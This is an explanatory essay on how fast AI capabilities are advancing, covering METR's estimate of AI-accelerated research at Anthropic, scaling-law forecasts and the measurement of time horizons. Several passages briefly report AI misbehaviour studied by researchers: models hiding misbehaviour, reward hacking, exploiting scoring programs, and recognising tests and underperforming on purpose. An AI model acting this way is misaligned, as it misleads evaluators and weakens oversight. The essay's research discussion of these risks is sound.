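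Christiano's "slow takeoff", in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, is slow only compared with a faster takeoff. At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, which would already be an upheaval, and the one-year doubling might follow soon afterwards. Christiano points out that a slower takeoff means faster progress in the near future, because AI has large effects earlier. The term therefore doesn't imply that governments would have decades to respond.

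The response may not speed up with the technology. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Workers also need time to retrain, and officials to understand what they are regulating. AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by monitoring other AI systems or taking over routine work so that researchers have more time for oversight. But researchers might spend that time making models more capable instead.

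### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. A small METR team worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

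Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining results on many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

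METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. So far AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make major contributions to the core parts of model training on its own, although employees described early signs of this.

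Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and a company worried about a race has good reason to withhold such details. But the public is left with benchmark scores that could fit either a modest speed-up or a large one, and METR's word that the hidden evidence supports the larger figure.

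The assessment is also an example of delay. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI is the plausible cause, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, long enough after 15 July for a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months to have doubled again.

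People who could see only public models had less evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone would fit a single step up followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look likely. Ryan Greenblatt, who follows these trends closely, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

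Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates that AI must be making researchers roughly ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

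Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for judging whether the acceleration will compound or level off.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published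 on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

An interview is weaker evidence than a report with figures, and the change may reflect newer models or a looser way of speaking. But Cotra's arithmetic shows how both statements could be true. If AI doubled what DeepMind's researchers get done, software would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would be only 20% to 30% faster. AI could therefore be a major help to the researchers while its effect was still hard to see in an index. DeepMind's steady trend is good evidence against a twofold acceleration there before October, but not against substantial help from AI.

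### Do organisations set the pace?

The effects of AI may not accelerate even if AI research does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how quickly the models improve. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

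Narayanan and Kapoor made the fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their factories around it. If AI follows that pattern, a tenfold rise in ability during a year's delay matters much less than it seems to, because people won't yet have found uses for most of the new ability. Society would have time to notice and correct problems among early adopters before others follow.

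Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the measured progress carries over to research as a whole. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding about Anthropic doesn't contradict them, because it is limited to well-specified tasks.

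They conclude that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning some models or restricting access to them can't be enough. Resilience also helps when growth outpaces the response because it doesn't depend on forecasting which ability will arrive when. A website owner who can install an update within hours is safer whether a person or an AI finds the next flaw, and whether that happens this year or in 2030.

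This argument is persuasive for harms that need organisations to cooperate. Mass unemployment requires employers to reorganise their work around AI, and the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires governments to do the same. The argument is much less persuasive for harms that don't need such cooperation, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital he attacks may need a year to replace its old software. Slow organisations delay the effects that depend on them, but also lengthen $L$.

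AI companies are another exception, because they can use their own models for research as soon as the models work, often before the public hears of them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Kapoor and colleagues can answer that the results of faster research still have to pass through the same slow institutions before they change much outside the laboratory, but those institutions would then have to deal with several years of progress at once.

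### Telling the two views apart

Much of what happens in the next few years will fit both views, so a record benchmark score or an embarrassing mistake would do little to show which is right. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) reports that people from the two sides agree AI will behave much like an ordinary technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expect models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 and still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

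Open-ended research is a better test. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models. If expert reviewers start accepting the papers within a few months of gains on benchmarks, the gap between benchmark performance and open-ended research is closing, and the feedback loop has fewer obstacles than Kapoor's team thinks. If reviewers keep rejecting the papers while benchmark scores climb, METR's twofold figure is weaker evidence of how soon AI could run the research itself.

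The pace of progress should also become easier to interpret, because a one-off gain from better coding tools would leave Anthropic improving at a new, steady rate, whereas a compounding loop would keep raising that rate. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide their spending between staff and computing, how researchers use their time, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. If progress accelerated while companies relied less and less on human researchers, the case for the loop would be much stronger. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest reporting some of them confidentially to governments.

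None of this would show whether society is keeping up, which depends on how long the response takes. For software flaws, people can measure that directly by comparing the time from a fix's release to the first reliable attack with the time most sites take to install the fix. With the PHP flaws, a skilled team needed about four days to build an exploit that worked on ordinary servers. If the time to a reliable attack shrinks from one emergency to the next and the time to install fixes doesn't, ability is growing faster than the response. If both shrink at a similar rate, Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations can adapt, at least in a field where they have had decades of practice.

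## How well can future capabilities be predicted?

People who call AI progress predictable may mean that they can forecast a model's average performance, whether it will have a particular ability, or when some model will have that ability. Forecasts of average performance are often accurate to within a few per cent. Forecasts of a particular ability are fairly accurate if weaker models already show some of it, but much less accurate if they show none. Forecasts of dates can be wrong by months or years, partly because developers keep changing how they train their models.

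### Scaling laws

The most reliable forecasts in AI are forecasts of pretraining loss. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit a formula called a scaling law, which they then use to predict the loss of a much larger model. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a standard form:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

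Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the small models. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can always predict the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from finite model size and finite data. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the extra loss from model size, for example from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Each step brings a smaller gain, but the pattern is regular enough to extrapolate.

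One reason for this regularity is that the loss averages over so many kinds of text that a sudden gain in one skill barely changes it. Another is that the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. How the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens doesn't affect the loss, but it strongly affects the score on a multiple-choice test.

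### From loss to test scores

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows where predictability is lost between the loss and the test score. A multiple-choice score starts from the probability the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write. The test program divides this by the total probability of the listed options, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. It then gives a point if the right option has the highest probability.

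The researchers measured, question by question, how closely each of these quantities followed training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, this was true of only about 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

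The wrong options cause the trouble. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. If the three wrong options get 20% each, the model earns the point, but if one of them gets 50%, it doesn't. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Here is an invented example with three models of increasing size:

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probability of strongest wrong option | Result |
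|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 5% | Right |

The probability of the right answer doubles each time, but the result changes from right to wrong and back.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the result. Schaeffer's earlier team had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear, but it doesn't restore the lost predictability, since it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. This may be difficult, because at any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Their explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests, and the largest model they studied had 13 billion parameters.

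Forecasters can still do quite well by going through the loss. Bhagia and colleagues first use a scaling law to predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a particular test, rather than on general text. They then convert this task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The curve is flat near the level of guessing when the loss $L$ is high, steep around $L_0$, and flat again near the top. They estimated all the constants from 16 small models, which together took about 1% of the computation of the two large models whose scores they wanted to predict. The larger of these had 13 billion parameters and used about 200 times as much computation as the biggest small model. These were the results for it:

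| Test | Predicted score | Actual score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

For both large models, the errors were about 2 points or less on the first four tests and averaged 6.9 points on the other four. The ARC forecasts were so far off because the errors in the two steps added up. The first step predicted too high a loss, and the second predicted too low a score for any given loss.

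The choice of tests makes the method look slightly better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests on which the small models' scores didn't rise steadily with size, and such tests are hard to forecast. They also scored models by the probability of each full answer, because models can't reliably answer with a letter until they have several billion parameters. Forecasting that skill before it appeared would have been more impressive.

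Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should skip the loss. Working at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and related accuracy directly to training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The curve is the same kind that Hu and colleagues used with PassUntil, but with compute in place of parameters. If each tenfold increase in compute halves $-\log Q$, a model that scores 25% will be followed by models that score 50%, 71% and 84%, each trained with ten times as much compute as the last.

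They predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used to fit the curve. In a comparison with two versions of the two-step method, the direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7%. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct forecasts did worse, with an average error of 4.7%, and the forecast for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was off by 5.6 percentage points. The direct method seems better over this range, but the range is short compared with the 200-fold extrapolation that Bhagia and colleagues attempted.

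The curve also depends on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text without the added mathematics and code, scores on those subjects stayed close to guessing. Someone who knew only how much compute a developer had used could therefore be wrong about whether the model can program.

All these forecasts are for base models, but people mostly use post-trained models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained models and estimated the attainable score for a given amount of pretraining compute, defined as the score that 98% of models with that much compute fall below. For 10²⁴ operations, the estimated attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

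This boundary was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next three months. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising because developers were getting better results from the same amount of pretraining.

This is useful for planning a training run, but it's a fairly easy test of forecasting. The forecasts reached only a few months ahead and covered only amounts of compute already in the data. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the target share by just 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

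### Abilities that no model shows yet

For safety, the most important forecasts are often about abilities that current models don't have. The direct method doesn't help with these, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to models that scored at least five points above guessing. Repeated attempts can reveal an ability that a model shows once in a thousand tries, and Jones and colleagues used a related idea to forecast rare harmful replies. But if a model never succeeds, repeated attempts give forecasters nothing to extrapolate from.

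Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal earlier. Fine-tuning a model means training it further on examples of a particular task. When they did this, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples made it appear earlier still. They fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples, and described the pretraining loss $E$ at which the ability appears after $D$ examples as

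$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This let them forecast how low the loss must be before a model shows the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks where the copies of the small model did about as well as guessing, while models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did better. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how far ahead the method could predict, they removed the best copies and repeated the test with the weaker ones. On MMLU, they could predict the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

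By comparison, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems. If the compute in the largest training runs doubled every nine months, Snell and colleagues' leads would amount to eight to 19 months of warning. Better algorithms would shorten the warning, because developers would need less compute to reach the same loss.

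They also predicted that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters (probably between 250 and 500 billion) to start solving the difficult programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. They couldn't check this, since the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. The method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. It also needs a set of worked examples, which would be dangerous to create for a skill like designing a weapon.

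Another approach is to look inside a model during training for something that has to develop before the ability can. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. Induction is much like the repeated-sequence task on which Baherwani and colleagues saw sudden jumps at times that varied randomly between training runs. A model usually learns induction after one of its attention heads has learned to look back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models with the same settings but different random starting points. They learned induction between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training, and the change in the attention head gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run.

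The overall training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would learn induction, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a different model size and data, and in nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

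Howe also looked for ways to make the forecast fail. In one artificial language, looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons, so the warning sign appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented the model from learning induction. These false alarms stopped when Howe also required an early sign of the ability in the model's behaviour. Changing the speed of learning or the amount of data per step also made the fixed 975-step rule useless. It worked better to multiply the number of steps before the warning sign by about 1.19, which correctly predicted when the ability would appear in all five runs of a final test.

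This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be predictable, but the experiments were very small. The models had two layers, the language was artificial, and all the training ran on one consumer graphics card. Howe says the results don't show that the method would work on the most advanced models. Researchers don't know the early signs of most dangerous abilities, and a developer that trains a large model only once can't measure how often an alarm would be false. Even if the method worked at full scale, the warning would come when the model was 84% of the way to the ability. That might be enough time for a developer to pause training, but not for a government to prepare hospitals or power companies.

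*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that applied similar methods to another behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. The predictor used measurements from the training process. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, it would give the first a higher risk score 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer relying on it would still face many missed warnings or false alarms.

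### Forecasting dates

A forecast of a date needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving as well as how far it has to go. If time horizons double every $T$ months, the time needed to get from $X_0$ hours to $X$ hours is

$$t = T\log_2\frac{X}{X_0}$$

At METR's latest pace, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months. If it doubled only every seven months, that would take 43 months. If the starting horizon is half as long as METR thinks, the date is only one doubling time later. An error in the pace therefore matters much more than an error in the starting point, unless the error in the starting point is very large.

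*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of forecasting test scores by using each to predict newer models' results from those of older models. The best method used a model's release date to predict its general ability across several benchmarks, then used that ability to predict its score on a particular test. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points. Using training compute instead of the date raised the error to 10.5 points, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in algorithms. Some of the forecasts covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of how accurate longer forecasts would be.

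For tests of AI agents, they used a similar method based on ratings from people who compared chatbots' answers. In early 2025, it gave the following dates for the best agents on the first two tests, and for agents with an ordinary set-up on the third:

| Target | Best guess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
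| 90% on Cybench (hacking exercises) | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Human expert level on RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The same forecast put the best agents at 87% on SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026, about two months before its best guess for when they would reach 90%. But the interval around that guess extends as much as a year and a half past it. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had results from only eight leading models, and their interval is almost eight years long, so it would be hard to plan around the date they predict.

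Cotra's forecast of time horizons is easier to compare with events. In January she guessed that they would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also completed a few precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

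METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours seems to favour the January guess, but it came from new and harder tasks, so it is probably on a different scale from METR's earlier estimates. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about five hours in February, whereas METR's estimate at the time was 12. The March guess might look much better on the old tasks.

Cotra also suspected that the time horizon might stop making sense as a measure. People usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces, so an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might keep making progress on much longer projects. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large number of software projects. In that case, someone could predict the time horizon correctly and still badly underestimate what AI can do.

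Forecasts of more distant milestones can shift by more than a year within a few months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the project's forecasters moved his median estimate for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He changed his estimate partly because of a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements.

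A particular ability can also arrive well before its own trend suggests. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. That June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage at finding new flaws was less clear. Anyone planning their defences around the trend would have expected exploits of that quality in about November. That error is small for a long-range forecast, but it would leave a company about seven months less than it had planned for to replace its old software.

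### When the training method changes

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that whatever produced past improvements will continue to do so. For several years, models improved mainly because developers put more compute into pretraining. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A formula that contains only parameters and pretraining data does not account for this reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that, on hard mathematics, base models score well below what post-trained models with the same pretraining compute can reach.

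Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. The best score on the index rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in December 2023. Anyone who expected the same gain over the next two years would have predicted about 143 for December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that level in April 2025, about eight months ahead of that forecast, and by December the best score was 154. The size of the error is uncertain because the score of 109 has a range of 89 to 116.

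Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted later models' scores. On three measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

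The evidence fits a change in training method, but doesn't prove that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. Developers also started letting models use more computation when answering, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. The estimated April turning point on the index came five months before o1-preview, although nobody can date such a change precisely from a few dozen models. The measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

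Pimpale and colleagues warned that nearly all their data came from the period when pretraining drove progress, and that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. They could not estimate by how much, because a new method has no past results to fit a curve to.

Developers find small improvements in method all the time. A trend over time already includes their average effect, so these improvements don't usually break it. A trend breaks when one change is much more important than usual, or when developers suddenly start spending heavily on something they had hardly used before.

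Zhang and colleagues offer a practical way to notice a break in the relationship between compute and ability. If only 2% of new models should score above a boundary and many more do, the old relationship no longer holds. But this works only after the new models exist, and even then the new trend is hard to predict. In Epoch AI's tests, several accelerating curves fit the data about as well as the pair of straight lines did. Some of those curves lead to steady progress and others to an explosion within a finite time, and only results from later models can show which is right.

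## How accurately can present capabilities be measured?

A trend forecast can be no better than the measurements behind it, and measurements of a single model can be far off. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The same data still show fairly reliably how fast horizons are growing.

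### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR still calculates it in essentially the same way.

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The collection it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

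METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate.

Next, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

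$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that fit the model's results best. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates in March 2026 were a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which means that $\beta$ was about 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

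| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a 12-hour horizon should still fail almost one in five one-hour tasks. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

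### How far off a horizon can be

METR's intervals mainly reflect the choice of tasks. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing tasks at random from its collection and measuring how much the horizon changes, often by a factor of two in either direction. The intervals leave out several other sources of error, which METR (2026) examined in a March analysis of its own assumptions.

Estimates of a model's time horizon depend partly on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and a steep curve would give such failures almost no probability. The fitted curve therefore has to be shallow, which means it predicts more success on long tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves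 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

Measures of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A rough correction cut the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out that no correction is needed.

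In November, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) independently checked the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Treating these times as uncertain instead of exact widened the intervals around horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. METR had left these attempts out on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

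A systematic error in the human times matters more. If they were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be about five hours or about 28. But in every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is at most 12 days if horizons double every four months.

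### Why the growth rate is more reliable

A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many still shows correctly how much weight somebody has gained. Time horizons behave the same way on a logarithmic chart. Suppose that METR's contractors take $c$ times as long as the people it would ideally have tested. Every horizon is then too long by a factor of $c$, and

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

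Every point on the chart moves up by the same amount, so the line keeps the same slope and therefore the same doubling time.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. The tasks in METR's original paper spanned a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR estimated, and the shortest were right, the data would cover 12 doublings instead of 13. That is a small error in the long-run trend, but estimates of recent changes in pace use a much shorter range. One hour to 16 hours is only four doublings, and the same mistake would leave three, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 4.8 months.

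METR takes this possibility seriously. Tom Cunningham, who works there, points out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible bias in the opposite direction. If more skilled people tended to do the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require more of METR's data.

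### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when models solve so much of it that it can't show how much better the next model is. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty intervals for recent models. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so there was almost no data to constrain the long end of the curve.

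Because there are so few hard tasks, a handful can determine the result. Most of METR's tasks are secret, but the descriptions and solutions of 34 are public. Without those 34 tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. The drop could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers in training (contamination). Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation, and Opus 4.6 also did well on such tasks elsewhere. METR therefore thinks that the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks matter.

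A benchmark with secret questions can still overestimate how well models do real work. If a program can grade a task, developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, and models get a lot of this training. To avoid overestimating ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which it says is hard.

High reliability is even harder to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

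Results also depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that will give it tools, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. If METR misses such a problem, the measured time horizon comes out too low. Cheating makes it too high, so people review runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring program. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or even underperform on purpose, which good prompting alone can't rule out.

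### METR's new tasks

METR's 20 November update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. This creates a new difficulty, because the time those people take on a task doesn't show whether it would be hard for something more capable than they are.

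The update also included work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On test design, METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

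Those grades show that the newer models are better, but not by how much or how fast they are improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Progress in coding may be a poor guide to those trends, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction.

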